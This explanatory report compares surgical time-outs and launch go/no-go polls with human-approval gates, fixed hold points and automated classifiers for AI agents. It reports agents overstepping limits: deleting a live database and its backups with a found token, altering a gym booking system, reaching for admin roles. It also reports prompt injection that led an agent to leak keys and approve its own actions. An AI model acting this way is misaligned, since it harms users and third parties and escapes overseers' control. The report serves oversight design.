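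Timelier antibiotics probably account for a good part of the improvement in the eight-hospital study. Among patients who needed preventive antibiotics, the share who received them on time rose from 56% before the checklist to 83% afterwards. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the drugs, because patients often faced delays between the ward and the operating room. The rate of surgical-site infections fell by 2.8 percentage points, while the overall complication rate fell by 4 points.

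The clearest case is the hospital that Haynes and colleagues label site 5. Timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of eligible patients there, and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The share of patients with any complication fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop in the study. Yet teams there never completed all six of the study's tracked safety steps for any patient. The hospital apparently gained most of its benefit by fixing one serious fault, the failure to give antibiotics on time.

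This suggests that a hospital with good habits has less to gain from the checklist, although the checklist's question about antibiotics helped to prompt the change. In the high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Antibiotics cannot explain the whole improvement, however. At site 1, teams already completed all six steps in 94% of operations, and that figure barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they were part of a study. Haynes and colleagues found that the overall result did not depend on whether study staff were in the room, but being in a study could have changed how teams behaved even when no observer was present.

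Team training seems to reduce adverse events even without a checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a 2012 study by Bliss and colleagues in which 23.6% of earlier patients, taken from historical records, had an adverse event. The rate was 15.9% when the team had only had training, and 8.2% when it also used a checklist. Other changes since the earlier patients were treated may have contributed to the first drop.

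Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that a well-introduced checklist reduces complications, and weaker evidence that it saves lives. A government cannot count on the same benefit from requiring hospitals to report that they use a checklist.

### Helping junior staff to speak up

A time-out can catch an error only if the person who notices it says so. That person may be a nurse or a trainee who has to interrupt a senior surgeon in front of the whole team.

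The introductions are partly meant to help with this. Operating teams change often, and WHO wants everyone to know who the others are and what they can do. Students give their names too. A guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asks hospitals to check that everyone in the room will have a chance to speak before the incision.

The veterans' hospitals went further and trained clinicians to challenge one another when they saw a risk. The training borrowed from aviation, where crews learn to question a captain's decision. Surgeons attended the same sessions as nurses and technicians, so they learned to expect the challenge. Staff at the trained hospitals later reported better communication, according to AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient-safety website. Those reports came from people who had just been through the programme, and they don't show how often anyone stopped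 an operation.

The four large studies were designed to count deaths and complications, not how often anyone objected. Haynes and colleagues required introductions and briefings at all eight hospitals but could not measure how often teams held them. The case for these methods therefore rests on better results at hospitals that adopted them along with many other changes.

The attitude of senior staff also matters. WHO advises the heads of surgery, anaesthesia and nursing to use the checklist in their own operations, and warns of antagonism if they show no leadership. Formal responsibility can also make it harder to object. A draft of the University of Toledo's *Universal Protocol Policy* makes the attending surgeon responsible for completing the checklist, so a nurse who thinks the team has rushed it would have to tell that surgeon.

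### How the pause compares with a launch poll

In the surgical time-out, as in the launch poll, people with different jobs answer aloud just before an irreversible step. One unresolved concern should be enough to stop the work.

The surgical checklist has far fewer numerical limits. The pause before the incision has one, a 60-minute limit for antibiotics. Earlier, the team checks whether the patient may lose more than 500 millilitres of blood and, if so, should prepare extra intravenous lines and fluids. Many of the other questions are open-ended, and an anaesthetist can answer one of them by reporting no special concerns. Open-ended questions can reveal a danger that nobody thought to list, but an outsider reading the record later cannot tell whether an answer was considered or automatic.

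The count of sponges, needles and instruments at the end of an operation works more like a launch criterion. If the numbers do not match, the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, and may take an X-ray. Comparing the customer counts in the migration is the same kind of check.

Surgery also has no equivalent of the Eastern Range, which could block the Artemis II launch without needing NASA's agreement. Everyone who can object at a time-out belongs to the operating team and may have to work with the same surgeon the next day. The Joint Commission is independent of the hospital and sets rules, but it has nobody in the room to enforce them. When a scan is missing, the surgeon who wants to operate also decides whether to proceed without it, whereas the range officer who applies the safety rules has to ask someone else for a waiver.

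Unlike a built-in hold in a countdown, the surgical time-out leaves almost no time to solve a problem. A minute is enough to notice that the scan on the screen belongs to another patient, but finding the right scan may take much longer, and the patient is already under anaesthetic.

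## The view that a person should approve every consequential action

An AI agent chooses its steps as it works and may choose one that nobody expected, so people can't plan all its pauses in advance the way a surgical team plans its pause before the incision. Some developers and government agencies therefore want the agent to pause before any consequential action and let a person decide whether it may go ahead.

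### Why ask a person each time?

The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, recommends always having a human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations". Developers may choose how that person sees the request.

One reason to have a person approve every consequential action is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart.

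An approver also needs context. In another of the Directorate's examples, someone outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write to every file, so it deletes the logs. A person who saw both the command and the requester's name might well have refused. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies recommend human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before an agent deletes critical records.

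In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had approved neither step. An approval prompt would have let the user refuse, but it would not have protected the other customer if the user had been happy to take the place.

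Approval also creates a record of who agreed to what. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks teams that build agents for government to provide human reviews and audit records at each decision point.

If approvals are mainly meant to catch mistakes, better agents should need fewer of them. But Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that people should stay involved even as agents improve, partly to preserve human agency. On that view, a person's consent is worth having even if they nearly always give it.

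### From tool call to decision

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, uses the example of a user who tells an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The deletion goes through five stages:

1. The model proposes a tool call, in this case a database command to delete all orders from before 2025.
2. The software compares the call with a policy. Calls that only read data run at once, but this one needs approval.
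3. The software saves the state of the run and suspends it, without carrying out the command.
4. A person sees the name of the tool and the exact command, and allows or refuses it. For some tools, the person can also edit the call.
5. The run resumes from the saved state. If the person refused, the model receives the refusal and any reason given, and can try something else.

LangChain notes that a run can stay suspended for minutes, hours or days. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes nearly the same sequence and treats the resumed work as part of the original run.

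The saved state covers the agent's work but not the database. If the agent proposes a deletion on Friday and someone approves it on Monday, customers may have changed their records over the weekend, so the approver needs Monday's figures.

Reviewers can also miss a connection between two actions when each has its own prompt. In LangChain's example, the model proposes the archive file and the deletion in the same turn, and each produces a separate request. A reviewer who refused the archive file because it was going into the wrong folder but approved the deletion could lose the orders.

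The developer has to handle refusals carefully too. LangChain lets a person answer in place of a tool, which is useful when the agent asks a question. If the person uses this option to refuse a call, by typing "no, don't delete these", the model receives the refusal as a successful result. The rule that decides whether to pause also runs again when the work resumes. If it gives a different result the second time, the tool can run even though the reviewer rejected the call.

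The developer must decide what happens if nobody replies to a request for approval. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the system fail closed, meaning it refuses the action when approval is missing, late or unclear.

### Which actions need approval?

Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, sorts actions with a component called ActionGuard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent must ask for approval before uploading a file, which is labelled "always", but can scroll down a page, labelled "never", without asking. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", because one button might open a menu and another might buy a plane ticket.

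For the "maybe" class, a language model uses the proposed action and the task history to assess whether the action could affect someone's safety or security, be hard to undo, damage data or privacy, or affect other people. If any answer is yes or uncertain, the user has to approve the action. These criteria would probably have covered the gym's waiting list, although no developer is likely to have thought of that case.

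Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked with the default settings. When the researchers turned the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to copy out private keys. They also led it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so an approval step is of little use if the agent can give the approval itself.

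The test doesn't show how much ActionGuard contributed. The agent also ran in an isolated environment that held none of the user's keys or passwords, so some attacks would have failed even if the user had approved them.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying on a language model to classify actions if the model has read the same untrusted material as the agent. A web page that misleads the agent could also lead the model to classify a purchase as harmless. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final classification, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Magentic-UI follows this advice for uploads but not for clicks.

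AWS suggests, as a starting point, that agents read data freely, need one person's approval for low-risk changes, and need stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The stricter approval might involve several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

AWS's reliability guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, has different tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself, tells an operator about medium-risk ones as it proceeds, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. "Consequential" therefore has no settled meaning even within one company, since correcting a typing error in a customer's address would need a reviewer under the security guidance but not under the reliability guidance.

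For this view, how a system handles unclassified actions matters more than how many tiers it has. In LangChain's toolkit, a tool pauses only if the developer has listed it as needing review, so one that the developer forgot runs without review. By contrast, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe software that blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a safe list and sends everything else to a person. This fits the view better because an action that nobody foresaw is on neither list and therefore goes to a person.

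### Counting the prompts in the migration

Suppose the company has 12 customer tables to convert, and the agent writes one script for each. The table below compares two rules. Under the broad rule, which resembles LangChain's sample code with email added, the agent must ask before running any database command that isn't a simple read, writing any file outside its working folder or sending any email. Under the narrow rule, it must ask only before changing the live system or contacting outsiders. The call counts are invented but plausible.

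| Step | Tool calls | Prompts, broad rule | Prompts, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft a plan | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Write the scripts | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Run them on a copy, then check | 52 | 12 | 0 |
| 4. Take a backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Run them on the live system, then check | 52 | 12 | 12 |
| 6. Delete the old tables | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 7. Email the customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 38 | 25 |

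The broad rule produces 12 prompts at step 3 because the sample code checks only whether a command begins with "SELECT", the usual word for reading data. The check does not distinguish the copy from the live database. It can also miss a dangerous command, since in some database programs a SELECT can run a stored function that deletes records.

The totals depend heavily on how the developer built the tools. If the email tool sends one message per call and the company has 20,000 customers, step 7 alone produces 20,000 prompts. Step 6 produces only one prompt if the agent puts all 12 deletions in one script, even though the script does the same damage as 12 separate deletions.

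Neither rule requires a pause at step 2, when the agent might write a script that skips customers without a postcode. Someone could still catch the mistake at step 5, but only if the prompt shows the script, not just its file name. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences. For the deletions at step 6, that information should include the customer counts and the result of the test restore.

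The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, so they would probably not give an agent this job at all.

### How common are these gates?

The program n8n lets people connect apps and AI models into automated workflows. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 workflows that users had published as templates. They followed the connections from each model for up to six steps, checking for an action in an outside service, such as sending an email, and for a human approval step between the model and that action.

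Only 167 workflows, or 2.78%, had human approval. In 41.80%, the model's output passed through software logic, such as a format check, before it reached the outside service, and in 26.52% it went there directly. In most of the remaining workflows, the researchers could not trace a path to an outside action. Excluding those workflows, the share with human approval rises to 3.9%.

The method could overcount or undercount workflows with human approval. Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as having approval even if only one path included it. But they looked for explicit signs, such as an approval step or the phrase "wait for approval", so they would have missed a workflow that saves a draft email for a person to send, which also leaves the decision with a person.

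Public templates are often demonstrations, and companies may add approvals before using them. The design files also don't record whether anyone runs a workflow or answers its requests. The study is therefore good evidence that people who share workflows rarely include an approval step, but weak evidence about what companies do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents built on its models appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is a much looser test than requiring a person to approve each action. Anthropic's own model classified the calls using only the context available for each one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a developer is often at the keyboard.

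Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. People may therefore be checking least on the tasks where an early error can affect the most later steps.

### Delay, volume and lost benefit

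*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of coding agents at OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user. If each took 30 seconds to consider, users would have spent six hours on them in total.

The delay can be much longer than the time it takes to decide. An agent that starts work in the evening and needs approval ten minutes later may sit idle until morning. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely if nobody has planned for an absent reviewer.

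Users also find ways around the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that some switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, and that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Trębacz and colleagues use these examples to argue for automated review, but the examples are also a serious problem for anyone who wants more prompts, because people who turn off a strict rule are less protected than if they had kept a looser one.

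Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping basket, while two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The group was too small to show how common these opinions are, but the disagreement over the basket suggests that no single threshold will suit everyone.

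### Asking less often

Supporters of approval can answer the complaint about volume by requiring it for fewer actions. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* suggests that users give advance permission for functions that only read information, and keep approving deletions and broad changes by hand. This could remove most prompts, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. An agent that paused only for those would stop about once in 125 calls. But someone must first identify the irreversible calls, which brings back the problem of listing dangers in advance.

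Batching puts several approval requests into one interruption. LangChain can collect all the tool calls from one turn of the model, but the person must still decide on each call. For new agents, LangChain now recommends separate requests.

A company could go further and let a person approve a whole group of actions with one decision. But the agent may then take actions the person did not have in mind. Mozannar and colleagues found that Magentic-UI often took more actions within a step than the step's description called for.

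A time-limited grant lets one approval cover later actions of the same kind. AWS says each grant should apply to a specific command, form of input or resource, and that people must be able to revoke it. Riskier actions should need fresh confirmation at set intervals or not be eligible for these grants. In the migration, the head of the database team might allow the agent to run the 12 scripts on the live system for the next two hours. The software would still have to compare each script with the approved version, because the agent could edit a script after the grant.

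That grant and a single decision covering all 12 deletions reduce the narrow rule's 25 prompts to three: one before the live run, one before the deletions and one before the email. The company could have placed three fixed pauses at the same points, but the approval rule applies to every tool call, so the agent would also have to stop and ask if it tried to delete a thirteenth table.

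## The view that agents should stop only at a few fixed points

In a countdown, the launch director gives approval at a few moments, such as the start of fuelling and the end of the last hold, because going back is much harder after them. She does not approve every valve that the team opens. Some government bodies and software companies want people to supervise agents in a similar way. The agent works freely between a few planned hold points, and at each one a person compares the work with criteria written before the job began.

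### Saving attention for the expensive steps

The argument for this view is that human attention is limited. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of actions, so oversight needs "structured human decisions at defined intervention points". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training unit for software teams, places human decisions at points such as merging code, deploying it or gaining access to secrets, while analysis, formatting and routine checks go ahead without them.

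Suppose the head of the database team has one hour to supervise the customer migration. The narrow approval rule produced 25 prompts, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. Five holds would leave 12 minutes for each, enough to read a comparison of the old and new tables and look up some customers by hand.

A reviewer at a hold can also examine everything the agent has done so far, whereas an approval prompt usually shows only the next command. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically came several steps after the decisive error, so it is often better to examine the accumulated result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is some evidence that people engage with larger decisions.

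The other half of the argument is that strict criteria are easier to set before the work begins, when nobody has yet spent a week on it or promised customers a date. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes how NASA set criteria in advance for the Moon landings. At each go/no-go point, the team decided whether to commit the spacecraft and crew to the next phase, which was usually more critical than the last. NASA began working out the criteria while it was still designing the mission. About 90 days before liftoff, the astronauts and flight controllers began testing the rules in simulations, and they rewrote any that proved wrong or unworkable.

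The team had planned for a "no-go", which led to an alternate mission or an early end to the flight. A company needs the same preparation. If the only alternative to deleting the old tables is a week of improvised repairs, the person at the hold will struggle to say no. Microsoft asks for a rollback plan before any high-impact change.

### Six places to hold

A transition should have a hold point if going back would be much harder afterwards, or if a mistake there would undermine later checks. Six transitions meet this test in many long tasks.

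The earliest fixed point is approval of the plan. A reviewer can correct a bad plan at this stage by changing a few lines, before anything irreversible has happened. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined had a fault in the plan or the instructions around it.

The agent's first access to live systems matters because a command that is harmless on a test copy can do serious damage on the real one. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) describes an agent that mistook a developer's live database for a test database. Backups saved only part of the data.

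A company loses control of the consequences once an agent's action affects anything outside the organisation. Under Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scale, a company may lower an action's class if it can reliably restore the earlier state, but it may never lower the class of a disclosure.

A hold after the first case would let a reviewer inspect one finished example before the agent repeats the work on many more. A wrong address in one customer's record takes a phone call to fix, but the same mistake in 20,000 records may take months. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands.

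Destroying the fallback removes the means of recovering from everything that came before. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups because they were on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

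The last candidate is any change to the agent's own permissions or monitoring. An agent that can widen its access or switch off its logs can get around every other hold. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists access changes and bulk data operations among the common uses for human approval.

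In the migration, the holds fall as follows.

| Transition | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | After step 1, before it writes any scripts |
| First access to live systems | Before step 5, when it first needs a password that lets it change live data |
| From one case to many | During step 5, after the first of the 12 tables |
| Destruction of the fallback | Before step 6, the deletion of the old tables |
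| First effect outside the organisation | Before step 7, the email to customers |
| Change to permissions or monitoring | Whenever it comes up, since the plan should contain none |

The agent can take the backup at step 4 with a password that lets it read live data but not change it. If the company can't convert one table at a time because the tables depend on one another, the agent could convert a small group of customers first. Step 7 crosses two transitions at once, because the email leaves the company and goes to everyone. Sending it first to staff, then to 50 customers, and then to everyone would separate them.

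### Commit criteria for two of the holds

"The backup looks fine" is not a useful criterion, because two honest people can disagree about whether it is true. Before the agent runs its scripts on the live system, the company might require four things:

- Someone restored the backup on a separate machine that day, and every table had the number of rows recorded when the backup ran.
- The scripts ran without errors on a copy less than 24 hours old, and every customer number in the copy's old tables appeared exactly once in its new ones.
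- The script files are identical to those used in that trial.
- The trial took less than half the time set aside for the live run.

The age limit on the copy guards against another trial like the earlier one, which did not show that the script skipped customers without a postcode.

Before the agent deletes the old tables, the criteria need to establish that nobody will want them back:

- Every customer number that was in the old tables when the live run began appears exactly once in the new ones.
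- The name, address and account balance match for every one of those customers.
- No program has used the old tables for seven days.
- Someone restored the backup again that day, and it is stored in an account that the agent cannot reach.

Comparing individual customer numbers is a better test than matching row counts. If a script loses 40 customers and duplicates 40 others, the row counts still agree. The counts can also differ when nothing is wrong, because customers who sign up after the live run appear only in the new tables.

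Someone other than the agent should write the comparison program. An agent that wrongly assumed every customer had a postcode could build the same assumption into the check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns of this risk when the system that acted also produces the explanation and validation people use to judge its work.

Software can enforce some criteria without a person. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agents' memory, separates tentative records from committed ones and blocks irreversible tool calls while relevant records are still tentative. In its main example, an agent cannot issue a refund until it has committed or withdrawn the belief that the customer is eligible. A committed belief can still be false, so the migration also needs criteria that measure the data itself.

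### Making a hold mandatory

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that makes the agent stop before step 6, which a written rule alone does not do. The design treats the workflow as a graph, with a node for each step and arrows to the steps that may follow. The paper calls a human approval step a barrier.

A single barrier can protect an irreversible step only if every path from the start to that step passes through the barrier. Graph theorists say that such a barrier "dominates" the step.

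A company can easily put a barrier in the wrong place. Suppose that after the live run, the agent compares the old and new tables. If they match, the head of the database team reviews the result and the agent deletes the old tables. If they don't match, the agent repairs the script, converts the missing customers and then deletes the old tables. The company put the approval only on the first branch because it expected the tables to match. The agent can therefore delete the old tables without approval on the repair branch, which is the riskier one. Moving the barrier to just before the deletion, after the two branches join, closes this gap.

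Sometimes different branches need different approvers. For instance, the finance director might have to approve deleting a table that contains payment records, while the head of the database team approves deleting any other table. Neither barrier dominates the deletion, but together they form a cut, meaning that every path to the deletion crosses at least one of them. Each path must cross the right one, so the database head's approval would not count for the payment table.

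A validator checks this layout in advance. When the agent reaches the irreversible step, a separate component called the commit adapter carries out the action, and only the adapter holds the password or other credential for it. The adapter acts only if four conditions are true:

1. **Coverage.** The path that the run actually followed is part of the validated plan and includes a completed barrier of the right kind for that path.
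2. **Fixed policy and records.** The decision was made under the same version of the approval policy, and the same state of the approval record, that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. **Same artifact.** The file or other item that the adapter is about to use is exactly the one approved. The adapter compares hashes, which are short codes that change if the content changes. If the reviewer edited the item, the approval covers the edited version.
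4. **Valid reuse or automation.** An earlier approval can count again only if the circumstances match, the reviewer's credentials are still good and the system writes a new record that traces back to the original decision. An automated decision counts only if the policy allows it and its checks pass.

If the agent added a thirteenth table to the deletion script after the head of the database team approved the script, the hash would change and the adapter would not run it. An approval given under last year's policy would fail the second condition. The fourth condition means that a "human" barrier can open without a new human decision, so a company that wants a person to approve every deletion has to include that requirement in its policy.

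Under these conditions the script can't change, but the contents of the database can, so the company should have software repeat the comparison immediately before the deletion, even if the approval is still valid.

### Paths outside the plan

A validator can check only the paths it has been given. Bindschaedler and colleagues call it a "misplaced barrier" when the plan appears fully covered but the agent takes a path that isn't in the plan.

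Something similar happened at PocketOS. Railway's dashboard kept deleted storage volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its older programming interface, which let software send commands directly, deleted them immediately. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab says the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used that interface. The delay covered only one of the two ways to delete a volume, so it had the same weakness, even though it was not a human approval.

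Keeping the credential away from the agent closes such paths, provided the agent can't reach another copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents often can, since they typically run commands with the user's own credentials accessible. Their design assumes that a company has solved this problem.

A worked example from Anthropic shows how a smaller version might look. An insurer's agent can freely release software to a development environment but must ask before releasing it to a staging environment, where teams try out new versions. It cannot release to customers without a change ticket that the release manager has approved for that exact version. If the script that enforces this fails to start or times out, the release does not go ahead.

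Anthropic also points out that the example script identifies each environment by its server's name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name. A server called "deploy-dev" could therefore point at the live system. Anthropic's remedy is to make the live deployment server check the ticket as well, so that the barrier protects the deployment itself and not only the usual route to it.

### What the tests of Guarded Commits covered

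Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans. Some were sound, while others had a missing barrier, the wrong kind of barrier or a barrier that covered only some paths. The validator classified every plan correctly. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on the faults they chose, but the test did not include an agent trying to get around the adapter. The plans had no loops, so a workflow that retries a failed step must first be written out as a finite series of attempts.

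A second test replayed 271,035 records of past code review, translation and writing assistance. Wherever a record included the finished item, the system reproduced its hash. The researchers also tried an automation rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed checks on vocabulary, length and structure. In roughly 63% of the cases that only this rule would have skipped, the human reviewer had made a different decision. Some had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the checks were not designed to assess. Work can evidently meet every measurable criterion and still need changing, so a person at a hold point should be able to object for reasons outside the written criteria.

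The researchers did not compare the design with a working approval system. The design also allows only one decision-maker at each barrier, so it does not yet cover a poll in which any of several people can stop the work. They also note that a valid approval does not mean the reviewer was right.

### Is an agent's run enough like a launch?

Hundreds of people rehearse for a single launch, and engineers understand the physics well enough to set limits for thousands of measurements. But a company may run agents thousands of times a day on tasks nobody has seen before. It cannot rehearse each task for 90 days, and it may not know which measurements matter.

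One reply is that a company can identify the dangerous transitions without predicting how the agent will reach them. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work partway through, treats the proportion of irreversible actions in a task as a property of the agent's tools, which a company knows before the run begins. For example, an agent with no tool for sending email cannot email customers, whatever it plans.

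This works well for an agent with a short list of specific tools, but badly for one with a shell, which can run almost any command. Labels on tools can also be unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi compared the safety hints supplied with 481 tools with their own draft ratings, and the two put 118 of the tools in different classes. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the ratings called for approval. The ratings may be wrong in some of these cases, so a company could not safely rely on either the hints or the ratings without checking them.

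Another reply is that the launch criteria did not come from physics alone. Before Apollo 11, the flight controllers wanted constant data from the lunar module during its descent to the Moon, while the astronauts thought voice contact would be enough for part of the way. Simulations showed that the controllers could do without constant data but needed enough of it for each decision on whether to continue. A trial on a fresh copy of the database can likewise show that a criterion is too strict, too loose or impossible to measure in time.

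This reply is convincing for the migration, because the company has a copy to practise on and good reason to spend a few days preparing. It is less convincing for the many small, unfamiliar jobs that people give to agents. For those jobs, a company can reuse holds for types of action, such as deploying software or changing access rights, but it will have fewer criteria specific to the job. The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which at least gives companies a reason to start with more holds than they expect to keep.

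### Harm that builds up between holds

An agent can also do damage through many steps that each look harmless. It might read a confidential customer list, summarise it in a working file and later include the summary in a web search. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for supervising agents that use tools, reports that existing safeguards each monitor only part of a run, such as the prompts or the individual tool calls. It recommends examining the combined flow of the task before any irreversible effect becomes final.

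Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler form of this idea on recorded runs. Once the agent had read data, their software assigned the strictest class to any action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. This rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify it, compared with 18 under a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The extra protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But all 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of gradual harm.

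Setting a total in advance can limit some gradual harm. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. The system blocks anything beyond those limits, so small overpayments cannot add up indefinitely before someone checks them. The company in the migration could similarly limit how many customer records the agent changes before the next hold.

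In the launch model, software also monitored the rocket throughout the countdown, and the team could call an unplanned hold at any time. A company that copied only the planned holds would leave out much of what made the model safe. IMDA likewise recommends automated monitoring alongside approvals, with alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool.

The person deciding at the next hold point may receive a poor account of what the agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a summary can hide when the decisive action occurred. The reviewer should therefore have access to the full log, and the go/no-go criteria should rest on measurements of the result where possible.

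### Steps that nobody listed

The hardest problem for fixed holds is an irreversible step missing from the list. NASA had the same problem with Apollo. Keyser reports that the team had already analysed about 80% of the problems that arose in flight and written rules for them. Controllers solved the other 20%, which were new, with the reasoning they had used to write the rules, but Keyser considered this less desirable because there was little or no time to test the answer. An agent working overnight may have nobody watching who could step in to solve a new problem.

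A company can reduce the number of steps that require a stop by making actions reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that it also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data with one command. This protects even customers who had not listed deletion as a danger. It does not cover emails or payments, and a deleted volume can be recovered only if somebody notices within two days.

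The system can refuse any remaining action that is not on a list. IMDA recommends denying by default any action an agent attempts that has no approval policy, and Waghmare and Sufi place unrecognised tool calls in the strictest class. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats fixed checkpoints as suited to steps known in advance to need oversight, and escalation to a person as suited to cases that nobody can specify beforehand.

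Refusing unlisted actions is probably the best answer to the objection, but it gives up part of the original view. If the list of permitted actions is short, an agent on an unfamiliar task will repeatedly need actions that aren't on it, and a person will have to decide each time. This brings back the prompts that fixed holds were supposed to remove. If the company lengthens the list to avoid them, it is more likely to permit something dangerous by mistake.

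## The view that an automated check should decide and people should handle exceptions

Software can instead judge an unlisted action when the agent proposes it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents in which a second AI model reviews risky tool calls before they run. A person gets involved only when the agent is repeatedly refused or asks for help.

One argument for this arrangement is that an AI reviewer does not get tired or bored, so a company can have it check every risky command in a run that lasts all night. The launch sequencer also ran automated checks before liftoff, but it compared measurements with set limits, whereas an AI reviewer has to judge what a command will do and whether the user wanted it.

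Separating the job of reviewing actions from the job of completing the task should also help. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run.

If an automated check makes the routine decisions, people are free to follow the work as a whole. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks policymakers should ask whether people are in a position to notice trouble and step in.

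### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to the online guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

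Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a guide for users, sets out the order of decisions:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or company has written. These can allow a command, refuse it or require a person to approve it.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from a few sensitive ones such as its own settings.
3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.
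4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns of the refusal and tries something else.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that allows all Python commands, because such a rule would let the agent's most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

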